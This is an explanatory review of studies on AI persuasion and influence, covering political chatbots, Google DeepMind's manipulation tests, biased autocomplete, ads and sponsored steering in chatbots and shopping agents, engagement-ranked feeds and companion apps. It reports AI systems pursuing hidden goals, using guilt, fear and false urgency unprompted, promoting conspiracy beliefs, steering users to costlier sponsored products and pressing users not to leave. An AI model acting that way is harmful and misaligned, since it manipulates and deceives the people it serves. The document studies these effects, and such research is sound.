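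A later study shows how much AI's persuasive advantage depends on the amount it writes. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared several models with human persuaders, including 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues, were paid to prepare for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000, but the AI still moved opinion 4.6 points more than they did. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 claims per conversation instead of about 37, and it did no better than debaters who had since been coached.

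This may not be rational persuasion. Listeners receive reasons, but they can't examine many of them when they hear 37 claims in 15 minutes. Participants were also bad at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that it had lied or made things up.

Hackenburg and colleagues offer several explanations for why more claims persuade more people, with different implications for agency. A longer list of claims may be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular listener, in which case she has changed her mind for a reason she can state. Or she may take the list's length as a sign of a strong case, which would be much closer to manipulation, since a weak case can also include many claims. The experiments don't show which explanation is correct.

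### Candidates, petitions and campaign advertisements

People may hold opinions about housing policy less firmly than opinions about a presidential candidate. In experiments by Hause Lin and colleagues, published in *Nature* in the same month as the *Science* study, chatbots argued for candidates in real elections. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that more than 2,000 Americans talked for about six minutes with a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 election. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, the shifts among opposing voters reached 10 points, according to The Star's *Studies* (2025). The American effect may have been smaller because voters had already heard so much about Trump and Harris.

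News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find* reports that about one in 25 participants in the US and one in ten in Canada and Poland said they had changed their voting intention. The studies did not observe how they voted. A commentary quoted by Nature Asia (2025) points out that the models also spread inaccuracies unevenly, even when told to stay truthful. Telling two rival chatbots to be truthful therefore doesn't guarantee that they will be equally accurate.

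*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared chatbots with methods that campaigns already use to persuade people. It tested seven models from four companies on 19,145 people. Its results are differences in the percentage of participants who supported a policy afterwards, not in their average position on a scale. In the first experiment, chatbots raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower in-state rate for college by 20.3 points, while a video of a human advocate raised it by 13.5. Chatbots arguing against a minimum wage increase raised opposition to it by 13.6 points. A technical fault had blanked out the matching video, so the comparison was with a campaign advertisement from an earlier experiment, which raised opposition by 5.9 points after adjusting for differences between the samples.

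Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least, though even Grok was more persuasive than the videos. The videos lasted 30 to 60 seconds, while a typical conversation had seven exchanges and over 600 words from the chatbot, so some of the chatbots' advantage may come from the extra time. It is also far easier for a campaign to show someone a short advertisement than to keep her talking.

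Chen and colleagues also reused the fact-heavy instruction from the *Science* study and found no overall benefit. The instruction helped Claude, Gemini and Grok slightly but cut GPT-4.1's effect from 17.1 to 12.7 points, so packing in evidence is evidently not the best approach for every model.

A change in someone's opinion is a poor guide to what they will do. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked 14,779 UK adults to sign real petitions, and counted only those who entered their name and email address on a website and clicked to sign. Conversations with AI raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other. The models and instructions that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Of eight strategies, arguing from facts about the issue raised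 signing least, by 16.2 points, while a mixture of all the techniques raised it by 23.7.

The likely explanation is that opinions changed mainly among people who did not support the petition, while signatures came mainly from people who already did. Someone who signs a petition for nuclear disarmament after years of favouring it has acted on her own values. A 20-point rise in signatures therefore isn't an equal loss of agency, and may not be a loss at all. Some of the strategies deserve suspicion, such as making people imagine how they would regret not signing, or building up from a small commitment to a larger one, but these worked only slightly better than plain information.

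### Google DeepMind's tests of manipulation

Those experiments measure influence but don't separate manipulation from honest argument. The nine Google DeepMind studies by Akbulut and colleagues come closer, because two versions of the same model pursued the same goal by different means.

Gemini 3 Pro had a hidden goal in both AI conditions, such as getting the participant to favour the riskier of two investment funds. In the explicit-steering condition, the researchers also instructed it to use particular manipulative cues. In the non-explicit condition, they gave it no such instruction and told it not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation. Participants in the third condition had no AI and turned over information cards instead. The cards also favoured one side, so the study compared a biased chatbot with biased information.

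Participants first rated their view from 0 to 100. Afterwards the researchers recorded whether those who were undecided or already leaned towards the goal had moved closer to it, and whether those who leaned away from it had crossed the midpoint. They also tested whether participants would act. In the finance studies, people divided an imaginary $1,000 between a safe and a risky fund, then decided whether to stake a real bonus of about a dollar on their choice. In the policy studies, they could give part of a $3 bonus to a civic group, and in the health studies they could trade some of their bonus for a trial of a food supplement. The funds, group and supplements were fictitious. In a second, less demanding test, the researchers asked people to sign a petition or request a talk with an adviser.

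| Subject | Beliefs | Petition or adviser | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | Both chatbots changed more than the cards; explicit steering was better at strengthening beliefs | No clear difference | More people staked money after either chatbot |
| Public policy | Both chatbots changed more than the cards, with no clear difference between the two | More people signed after either chatbot | No clear difference |
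| Health | Explicit steering reversed more beliefs; the other chatbot strengthened fewer than the cards did | No clear difference | No clear difference |

The health results may reflect the cards as much as the chatbots, because the cards, which presented comments from supposed focus groups, changed unusually many minds. Participants also found the model repetitive on health, perhaps because its safety training kept it close to its script. Results in India differed from those in the UK and the US in nearly every comparison, so a test in one country is a weak guide to results in another.

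Akbulut and colleagues used another AI model to check the policy conversations for eight manipulative cues, including appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, false promises and false urgency. At least one cue appeared in 30.3% of replies under explicit steering and in 8.8% without it, but the two chatbots' effects on policy beliefs and petition signing did not detectably differ. This is the best evidence that manipulative tactics may add little to the effect of one-sided argument. The 8.8% rate is still concerning because nobody had asked that chatbot to use manipulative cues.

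Cues differed in how they were associated with belief. People were less likely to change their beliefs in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so where it disparaged other people or cast doubt on the participant's surroundings. The model may have turned to guilt when someone was already resisting, so these correlations don't prove that guilt backfires. No cue was clearly associated with what people did.

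This is only partly reassuring, for two reasons. First, these were brief conversations with an unfamiliar chatbot, and guilt could work better from one the user has grown fond of, for example when a companion app pleads with her not to leave. Second, even the more restrained chatbot concealed its purpose. A participant who believed she was trying out an investment platform had no reason to discount its advice as she would a salesman's. Akbulut and colleagues themselves say that rational persuasion requires transparent goals, so a chatbot that uses no guilt, fear or false promises can still fail to meet that standard.

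### Whether personal tailoring helps

Many people have feared messages tailored to an individual's weaknesses since the consultancy Cambridge Analytica became notorious over claims that it had targeted voters by personality. There is conflicting evidence on whether such tailoring works. Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) found in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* that people rated AI-written political messages as more persuasive when the messages matched their ideology. People were also willing to give more money to politicians who used matching messages. The liberal message gained about $2 out of a possible $100 for each standard deviation by which a participant was more liberal.

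*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that customised messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. In the far larger *Science* study, Hackenburg and colleagues found that customisation had a small benefit, adding 0.43 points to a baseline of 8.5. They tried three methods, including training models on people's stated reasons for their views, demographic details and party affiliation, and none added more than a point.

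Part of the conflict comes from what each study measured. Someone may call a message persuasive because she already agreed with it, even though it had no effect on her views. Willingness to donate is stronger evidence of persuasion, but it too may reflect that people like politicians who share their outlook.

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* explains that tailoring can only help if people respond differently to the same message. For example, an argument about hospital queues might move older voters by 12 points and younger ones by 4, while an argument about rent does the reverse. If the groups are the same size, sending everyone the same argument moves them by an average of 8 points, and matching the argument to age moves them by 12. But if both arguments move both groups by about 8 points, matching gains nothing. The small effect of tailoring in the *Science* study suggests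 that people respond to the same message more similarly than advertisers assume.

The untailored chatbots in that study could still adapt to participants by answering whatever objections they raised, which may provide much of the benefit of a profile. The tailored ones had far less personal information than a chatbot that has stored a year of someone's confidences. Akbulut and colleagues leave highly personalised techniques aimed at vulnerable people to future work. For now, there is evidence against large gains from an ordinary voter profile, but it has little bearing on a chatbot with a long memory of its user.

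### From the experiment to ordinary life

Participants in these studies are paid to take part. In the contest with expert persuaders, they earned about £12 an hour, and a typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. Few people will talk to a political chatbot for that long without being paid. If, for example, a campaign persuaded 3% of voters to have such a conversation and moved them by 10 points, the average shift across the electorate would be only 0.3 points. That is far below the headline figure, though it could matter in a very close race.

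The researchers also instructed the models to persuade. An ordinary assistant that someone asks about a tax proposal usually has no such instructions, so the results don't show how much it sways the person asking. However, Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that campaigns and covert influence operations already use AI for two-way text conversations with the public. Knowing about the AI may not protect people much. Participants in the *Nature* experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them, and labelling messages as AI-written has not so far made them less persuasive.

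Much of the persuasive effect wears off within months. In the *Science* study, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month, and about a third remained in the American election experiment. The longest follow-up comes from the contest with expert persuaders, in which participants answered again five to ten months later. The AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect had dropped from 7.3 to 0.4, which was not statistically detectable. In a related experiment, AI raised donations to Save the Children by 21 pence out of a £1 bonus, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation.

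It is still remarkable that a fifteen-minute chat had any effect ten months later. The AI's effect also faded no more, proportionally, than the humans' did. This is some evidence against the idea that the AI merely overwhelmed people with its speed, because opinions adopted without much thought tend to fade faster. Fading protects people only if they don't have to act in the meantime. A vote cast the next morning counts even if the voter later changes her mind, and a bad investment may be hard to reverse. These studies also don't show what happens to someone who talks to the same chatbot every day, when each conversation could renew the effect of the last.

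Opposing campaigns can use the same tools. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) emphasises that the election chatbots worked in either direction. If rival campaigns had equally good chatbots and reached equally many people, their effects on an election might roughly cancel out, but this wouldn't protect the freedom of a voter who heard only one of them. Even with equal access, the companies that supply the models would have considerable power, since they can decide which positions a model will argue for.

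However, people who don't talk to a persuasive chatbot may read a misleading leaflet or listen to an angry relative instead, and they rarely reflect calmly on their own. Some of the models that Hackenburg and colleagues tested made more accurate claims than the human persuaders did. A voter who talked to two accurate chatbots on opposite sides could end up knowing more than most people do. These experiments don't show whether she would, because participants usually heard only one advocate on an issue.

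### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

The same ability can do people good. Costello, Pennycook and Rand found that conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories (*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, *Science*, 2024). The result is encouraging because such beliefs are reputed to resist evidence. Hackenburg and colleagues cite the study as evidence that conversations dense with facts can change minds, and note that earlier studies of AI persuasion, including this one, followed participants for up to two months.

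Suppose a man thinks that astronauts never landed on the moon, because the American flag in the photographs seems to flutter where there is no air. A chatbot explains that a horizontal rod held the flag out and that the ripples are creases in the cloth. The chatbot is trying to change his mind, and may change it a good deal, but it is using rational persuasion. Its explanation is true and addresses his own reason for doubting the landing. He can check it against the photographs, and he can reply that he has other doubts. The explanation would still be sound if he learned that the chatbot had set out to convince him.

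If the chatbot had instead made up a confession by a retired hoaxer, it would have manipulated the user into a true belief, and he might drop that belief as soon as someone showed him a more convincing forgery.

The same technique can also mislead people. Costello and other colleagues reported in 2026 that language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracy theories. To the user, a conversation that promotes a false belief could seem very similar to one that corrects it, since in both the model patiently answers every objection. Users can best tell them apart by checking some of the claims elsewhere, but participants in a timed experiment have little chance to do that.

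## Influence hidden in writing suggestions, product recommendations and advertising

AI can influence people who are busy with another task, such as finishing a sentence or choosing a novel, and who therefore don't recognise it as persuasion. People who discuss politics with a chatbot at least know that they are hearing an argument.

### How a writing assistant can change its user's opinion

When a writer pauses, an autocomplete tool suggests a continuation, which she can accept by pressing a key. If the tool suggests some opinions more often than others, she may include those opinions in her text and later come to hold them.

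In an early experiment on writing suggestions, *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. The rest had an assistant built on GPT-3, an older language model, which the researchers had secretly instructed to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad. People with an assistant were about twice as likely as those writing alone to argue for its side. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. The critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. Both effects were small, at about 0.2 standard deviations.

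Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and others later ran two better-controlled experiments, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026 (Dolan, 2026, *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*). In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools. Those given AI suggestions in favour of testing ended up nearly half a point closer to that position, on a five-point scale, than those who wrote alone. In the second, 1,097 people wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of felonies, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The researchers had recorded everyone's opinions weeks earlier, so they could see that individuals who used the assistant had moved towards the views in its suggestions, while those in the comparison group had not moved.

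Telling participants that the assistant was biased, either beforehand or straight afterwards, made no detectable difference to how much their views shifted. Unsung's *Their attitudes about the issues still shifted* quotes the paper's explanation that these messages were inspired by those in real AI products. According to Science News Explores' *Sneaky*, three-quarters of the people who received biased suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced". A warning probably has little effect on people who then read the suggestions and see nothing wrong with them.

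### Three explanations for the change

People's wish to save effort can explain at most part of the assistant's influence. Jakesch and colleagues found some support for this explanation, since the assistant most influenced the posts of people who finished in under 160 seconds. But the effect on the text was still about half as large among those who took four to six minutes. Participants also wrote 63% of their sentences entirely by themselves and accepted only 11.5% whole. Nor can saving effort explain why the assistant also affected participants' answers in a survey afterwards.

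A second explanation is that people work out what they think partly from what they have written, which psychologists call self-perception. The woman who accepted two unenthusiastic phrases about a junior colleague might reread her lukewarm assessment and conclude that she has doubts about the colleague. Williams-Ceci points out that other theories would predict the same shift. For example, people may change their opinions to avoid the discomfort of having written something they did not believe.

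About 30% of participants in the first of the 2026 experiments accepted none of the suggested words, and their opinions shifted too. Self-perception could still explain this if they wrote about the assistant's themes in their own words. *Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) found signs of this in 1,291 writing sessions. When writers had seen at least one suggestion on a topic, such as loneliness, their odds of writing about it in their own words were 1.65 times as high as when they had seen none. Part of that link may run the other way, because the tool continues what the writer has typed, so someone writing about loneliness will get more suggestions about it. Still, people with the critical assistant devoted more of their essays to addiction and bullying than people with the favourable one did, which reverse causation can't easily explain.

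Bhat and colleagues also interviewed 19 people while replaying their writing sessions to them. One had meant to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted suggested criticisms because "they weren't wrong". Others said they felt in control because they could always delete a suggestion, but they had no say in which suggestions appeared. People took about 31% of their text from the assistant but finished only about 7.5% sooner, because they spent so long reading its suggestions.

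The third explanation is that suggestions contain arguments the writer had not thought of, so changing her mind may be reasonable. To test this, Williams-Ceci and colleagues gave one group the assistant's arguments as a list before they wrote. The list changed opinions less than the autocomplete did. *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, an earlier version of the paper, concludes that new information does not fully explain the influence. That is probably right, though participants may have skimmed the list, while the autocomplete presented each argument when writers were looking for something to say. Jakesch and colleagues add that their assistants influenced the posts from the first sentence, whereas good arguments would more likely persuade people gradually.

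The three explanations are compatible, and the interviews suggest how they might combine. The tool supplies a topic, the writer agrees with it and adds an example from her own life, and the argument then feels like hers. She can examine that argument as well as any other, but she is much less likely to wonder which arguments the tool left out.

The assistants in these experiments were far more one-sided than most commercial ones. Jakesch and colleagues' assistants supported the chosen side in 86% of the complete sentences they suggested. The researchers measured opinions soon after the writing task, so their results don't show whether the shift lasts for weeks or whether daily use would add to it.

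### What ordinary assistants do to a writer's opinions

An assistant without a hidden agenda can still misrepresent its user. For *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) had 1,501 people in the UK write paragraphs about political issues. Claude, ChatGPT or DeepSeek then wrote another paragraph based on the participant's rating of the issue, notes or own paragraph. The researchers asked participants to edit the AI's paragraph until it reflected their opinion. They changed it only 23% of the time and preferred it to their own in 63% of cases.

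Readers rated the writers on scales from 0 to 100 without knowing which paragraphs involved AI. They rated the same people 4.5 points more extreme in their politics and 7.8 points more confident when AI was involved. Most writers had said they would not want AI to make them look more extreme. Yet in a follow-up, warning people that AI tends to do this did not change how often they edited the text or how often they preferred it. Telling the model to preserve the writer's position had no clear effect either.

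However, a writer may be surer of her opinion than her hesitant prose suggests. In about half of the cases where writers preferred the AI's version, they said it expressed their opinion better, so some of what the researchers call distortion may have helped them say what they meant. Politics is also an unusually contentious subject, and nobody in the study wrote about a colleague, so the findings may not apply to workplace assessments. But a manager who reads a confident assessment has no way of knowing that the confidence came from the software.

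### Advertising in chatbots in late 2026

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, called advertising a "last resort" in 2024, according to 24 Chasa's *Пускат реклами в ChatGPT, 95% от потребителите не носят приходи*. ChatGPT began showing ads to some Americans in February 2026. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reports that by 21 October, ads were available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns. ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users, but only those on the free plan and the cheap Go plan see ads. At launch, free users could refuse ads in exchange for fewer daily messages, according to Babel's *OpenAI почала тестувати рекламу в ChatGPT. Як це працюватиме*.

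Advertisers bid for attention much as they would on a search engine. According to Osmundson (2026), in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, a language model works out what the user wants from several turns of conversation and runs the auction. Qazinform's *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to 26 more countries* gives the example of someone planning a first marathon, who might discuss meals and then see an ad for grocery delivery. It also reports that OpenAI recommends starting with a maximum bid of $3 to $5 per click. If the user has left personalisation on, the system may also draw on their wider use of ChatGPT.

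OpenAI says that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers, and that it labels ads clearly and keeps them separate from the answers. Before the launch, Sims's *ChatGPT is getting ads soon, starting with free users* reported that OpenAI's first rules also excluded minors and conversations about health or politics. The labels have since become less prominent. AdExchanger's *ChatGPT Ads Is Expanding To New Markets And Exploring New Ad Formats* describes a change from a shaded box with "sponsored" at the top to an unboxed ad with the label off to the side. CNA's *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to 26 more countries* reports that OpenAI also began testing agents sponsored by businesses in September.

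Google shows ads in AI Mode, the conversational version of its search engine, and marks them "Sponsored". In October it announced ads there for ten more countries, including India, Canada and Australia, according to Engadget's *Google brings AI Mode advertisements to more countries*. Some ads appear very close to the advice. In a test described in May in vc.ru's *Google начала тестировать рекламу в ИИ-режиме в поиске*, a request for language-learning apps returned a list that included an ad for Duolingo as one of its items. Google has also dropped its policy of showing no ads to people who connect their email or photos to AI Mode. According to its help page, quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Ads Coming To AI Mode With Personal Intelligence*, ads may use summaries and inferences from those sources, though not the inbox directly.

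Google reports that people click on sponsored and ordinary product listings in AI Mode at similar rates, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Expands Ads In AI Mode In More Countries*. The ads may be as useful as the other listings, or many people may not notice which listings are ads.

### Whether shoppers notice, and what they choose

The best experiment on this is in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026). The researchers had 2,012 regular ebook readers choose a book from a catalogue of about 5,500, using either a search page or a chatbot built on one of five leading models. A fifth of the books had been randomly marked as sponsored, so a person who ignored the promotion would pick a sponsored one about 20% of the time. Afterwards the researchers asked participants whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books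 the system had favoured. The last column shows the average share of each person's guesses that were correct, with people who noticed no bias counted as zero.

| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Identified them correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Search page listed them first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot showed them first and described them neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot had instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
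| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot had instructions to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

About 34 more people in every 100 chose a sponsored book when chatbots were instructed to persuade them than when they read neutral descriptions. The chatbots seldom lied, but they wrote 67 more words about a sponsored book than about the others, related it to the reader's tastes and attached caveats to its rivals. These caveats and the perfunctory descriptions of rival books predicted people's choices better than praise for the sponsored books did. This doesn't prove which tactic worked, because the chatbots chose their own tactics.

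Sponsored choices fell from 61.2% to 55.5% with labels, but the drop was not statistically significant. Given the size of the groups, the labels could have had no effect or cut sponsored choices by as much as 12 percentage points. The comparison is also a little less reliable because the researchers tested the labels a couple of weeks after the unlabelled version, on different people. More than half of the participants who had a warning and labels still took a sponsored book, though this is not enough to conclude that labels are useless.

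Whether anyone was worse off is less clear. In every group, roughly a third of participants kept their book when they could have had a dollar instead. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, that share fell by about five percentage points in the groups that had used a persuasive chatbot and by only about one in the search group. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign that the chatbots had really convinced people. But a computer picked the sponsored books at random, so they were on average as good as the rest, and a reader lost little by choosing one. The experiment is therefore good evidence of process harm but much weaker evidence of outcome harm. Shoppers could lose more in a real shop, where the most heavily promoted products may be overpriced.

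ChatGPT's ads, as OpenAI describes them, are most like the neutral chatbot, because the model isn't supposed to argue for them. The 61% figure measures what would happen if a company abandoned that separation. Users might not object. *LLMAdBench (2026)* summarises a 2025 study in which people often failed to recognise personalised ads in a chatbot's answers and sometimes preferred the answers with undisclosed ads.

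### When an agent shops for its user

Models readily favour sponsored products when the company running them asks. *Just Ask for a Table (2026)* cites a test of 23 leading models, most of which recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative after only mild encouragement from the operator. It repeats the test on 12 models and finds that when the user asked for a comparison table, sponsored recommendations became 47 times rarer, on average, across ten open models and disappeared in two from OpenAI. A table probably works because it puts the two prices side by side, but it doesn't help someone who has already told an agent to go ahead and buy.

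Suppose a woman asks an agent to buy her a vacuum cleaner. Taking price into account, model A is worth $10 more to her than model B, but the maker of B pays the agent's company $15 more in commission. An agent working only for her would buy A, while one maximising the company's income would buy B, leaving her $10 worse off and the company $15 better off. The commission only moves money from the manufacturer to the company, so the company's larger gain doesn't make B the better choice overall. An agent that weighed both interests would buy A only if it counted each dollar of hers as worth more than $1.50 of the company's.

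The company might hold back for fear of losing her. Suppose she would stop using the agent if she noticed the bias, and her future business is worth $80. Steering her is then profitable only if the chance that she notices is below 15/80, or about 19%. In the book experiment, 22% of people noticed some bias when the chatbot had instructions to persuade, and 15% when it also had to hide those instructions. At those rates, steering her would cost the company an expected $17.60 without concealment and $12 with it, so the company would make money only if the agent concealed the steering.

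This can happen without anyone at the company ordering it. If its engineers try several versions of the agent and keep the one that earns the most per purchase, they will tend to keep one that buys B. Equal commission on both models would remove the bias toward B, but the agent would still earn more by buying a vacuum cleaner she didn't need.

### Search pages and salespeople

The conflict of interest predates chatbots. Insurance brokers and shop assistants have long earned commission, and search engines sell the most prominent places on their results pages. Salvi and colleagues note that many people already struggle to tell online ads from other content. In their experiment, moving from a search page to a chatbot made no clear difference when the chatbot described every book neutrally, so the conversational format alone is not the problem.

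Unlike a search page, a persuasive chatbot uses the same model to give advice and to promote products. A shopper can scroll past a block of ads or install software that removes it, but she can't remove the doubts a chatbot has raised about a rival product. She also knows what a salesman's job is and has usually only just met him, whereas the chatbot may have helped her with a tax return and a family quarrel, which gives her some reason to expect it to act in her interest. The chatbot's owner can change what it recommends to millions of people with one instruction, though a written instruction that an auditor can see is easier to prove than a salesman's hint.

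Salvi and colleagues did not include a human salesperson, so their results don't show that a chatbot sells better than a good human salesperson. A chatbot's customer can also get a second opinion more easily, by asking a rival company's chatbot the same question in a few seconds, although that won't help her much if both companies earn commission from the same manufacturer.

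## Designs that hold attention and make leaving hard

A company that sells advertising gains when users stay longer, even if they buy nothing, because it can show them more ads. Companies that sell app subscriptions also want to hold users' attention, since people who rarely open an app tend to cancel it. Designers can keep people using a product by making it better. They can also use dark patterns, such as a feed that never ends, which steer users towards something they would not choose on reflection.

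### How a recommender ranks posts

The social network X, formerly Twitter, has published much of the code behind its main feed. X describes a model that predicts how likely a user is to react to each post in various ways, and a formula that combines the predictions into one score. PPC Land, a trade publication, lists the reactions in the January 2026 version. They include liking, replying, reposting and lingering, which raise the score, and blocking, muting and reporting, which lower it. In simplified form:

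score = (weight of a like × chance of a like) + (weight of a reply × chance of a reply) + …

Suppose, for simplicity, that a feed ranks posts only by the chance of a reply, with a weight of 10. One post calls cyclists a menace, and 5% of the people who see it will reply angrily. Another explains how to mend a puncture, and 2% will reply. The insult scores 10 × 0.05 = 0.5 and the repair guide 10 × 0.02 = 0.2, so the insult goes to the top, even though 60% of people would call the repair guide worth their time and only 10% would say the same of the insult.

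If the company also gave satisfaction a weight of 1, the insult would score 0.6 and the guide 0.8, reversing their order. Any weight above 0.6 would do the same. But the system can predict satisfaction only if the company asks some users how satisfied they are, whereas the company records every reply automatically.

The real weights have changed often. In the formula that Twitter published in 2023, a like counted half as much as a retweet, and a reply counted as much as 27 likes, according to NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics. The Knight First Amendment Institute points out that the same formula gave a high weight to predicted negative feedback, so users could improve their feeds by marking posts they didn't want. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an unsigned, AI-assisted analysis of more recent code, finds that a reply has ten times the weight of a like. It explains that the weights multiply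 the predicted chance of each action, and people reply much less often than they like posts, so replies need a larger weight to affect the ranking. A high weight on replies therefore doesn't prove that a company wants quarrels, although this formula gives angry and grateful replies the same weight.

### Why time spent need not show benefit

Engagement means measured use of a product, such as clicks, replies, minutes spent or return visits. It is an unreliable guide to benefit because people often do things they don't later endorse. This is partly due to what economists call present bias, the extra pull of immediate rewards at the moment of choice.

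Imagine a woman in bed at midnight with a video app. The next video would give her 3 points of pleasure now and cause 4 points of tiredness tomorrow, and she counts anything in the future at half its value. She compares 3 with 2 and watches. At noon, both the pleasure and the tiredness would have been in the future, so she would have compared 1.5 with 2 and decided not to watch. After ten such videos she is 5 points worse off by her own noon standard, but the app has recorded ten videos watched to the end, and a recommender trained on those records will offer her more videos like them.

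Her judgement at noon can also be wrong. People may underrate how much they need an evening of silly videos, or tell a survey that they want serious news because it sounds better. A gap between what people watch and what they say they want is a reason to doubt that viewing figures show their preferences, but it doesn't prove that survey answers do.

### What users say they want from a feed

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) measured that gap on Twitter. In February 2023, they collected the first ten tweets the ranking algorithm would have shown each of 806 users and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. They mixed the two sets and asked the user about every tweet, including whether the user wanted to see others like it.

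Overall, users slightly preferred the algorithm's choices, by 0.06 standard deviations, but for political tweets they preferred the chronological ones by 0.18. The political tweets that the algorithm picked expressed much more anger (0.75 standard deviations) and left readers angrier (0.37). Twitter's internal tests had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site, even though it showed them political tweets they liked less. The slight overall preference for the algorithm's choices is some evidence against the view that engagement ranking only exploits weakness. Readers also felt a little happier after the algorithm's picks, as well as angrier, sadder and more anxious.

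*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), a study of young adults, found a larger gap. Feeds ordered by participants' stated preferences resembled an engagement-maximising feed less than a randomly ordered feed did, so the posts they wanted near the top tended to be ones that engagement ranking placed lower.

Ranking by stated preference can reduce political variety. When Milli and colleagues simulated such a feed, it was less angry and less partisan, but almost entirely because it dropped tweets from the reader's political opponents. Hostility towards those opponents stayed about the same. The young adults' feeds, by contrast, had about as much political variety as the engagement feed. The simulation had only about 20 tweets per person to rearrange, half of them chosen by the engagement algorithm, so it may have had few civil posts from the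 other side to include.

### Experiments on real feeds

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues paid 4,965 American users of X to use either the algorithmic or the chronological feed, assigned at random, for about seven weeks in 2023. Among people who had previously used the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic feed raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations but had no significant effect on well-being.

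People who switched to the algorithmic feed adopted somewhat more conservative views on policy and current events, but people who switched it off did not shift back. The researchers' explanation is that the algorithm had led users to follow new accounts, particularly those of conservative activists, and they kept following them after switching it off. A user can therefore turn off the algorithm with one click and still have a chronological feed that it helped to shape.

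Other researchers have used browser extensions to re-rank feeds without the companies' help. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, did this for ten days with 1,256 users of X. They used a language model to find posts that expressed partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes. Moving these posts down the feed narrowed the gap between people's feelings towards the two parties by about 2 points on a 100-point scale.

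In the largest test, reported in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 9,386 people to their usual feeds or to one of five alternatives on Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months around the 2024 US election. Some alternatives ranked compassionate or well-reasoned posts higher, and one added news from credible sources. On average across the five, daily use fell by 22 seconds on Facebook and 12 seconds on Reddit, but rose by 19 seconds on X. If X had already tuned its feed to hold people as long as possible, a change made for other reasons should not have increased the time they spent there.

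The new feeds slightly reduced hostility between supporters of the two parties and had no detectable effect on well-being. But people also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, mainly in the groups that received added news or posts that challenged political stereotypes. The effects may have been small partly because the extension worked only on desktop computers, while most people read social media on their phones. Stray and colleagues designed the feeds to reduce political hostility, not to help people stop scrolling, so the experiment doesn't show whether a less absorbing feed would make its users better off.

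### What companion apps reply to a goodbye

While a feed mostly rearranges posts that other people have written, a chatbot can write a new reason to stay at the moment someone tries to leave. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied this in companion apps, chatbot products sold mainly for friendship, romance or role-play.

People often say goodbye to a chatbot when they could just close the app, and this gives the software a signal that they are about to leave. De Freitas and colleagues found farewells in about 12 to 23% of conversations in three datasets. In some of those datasets, more than half of the longest conversations included one.

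The researchers then tested six popular apps, sending 200 farewells to each. They simulated the users, with GPT-4o writing four messages in a casual conversation before the researchers sent a goodbye. Of the 1,000 replies from PolyBuzz, Talkie, Replika, Character.ai and Chai, 374 met the researchers' definition of manipulative, which gives the paper's headline figure of 37%. The rates for these five apps ranged from 59% for PolyBuzz to 13.5% for Chai. The sixth app, a wellness product called Flourish, produced no manipulative replies, and including it lowers the overall rate to 31%.

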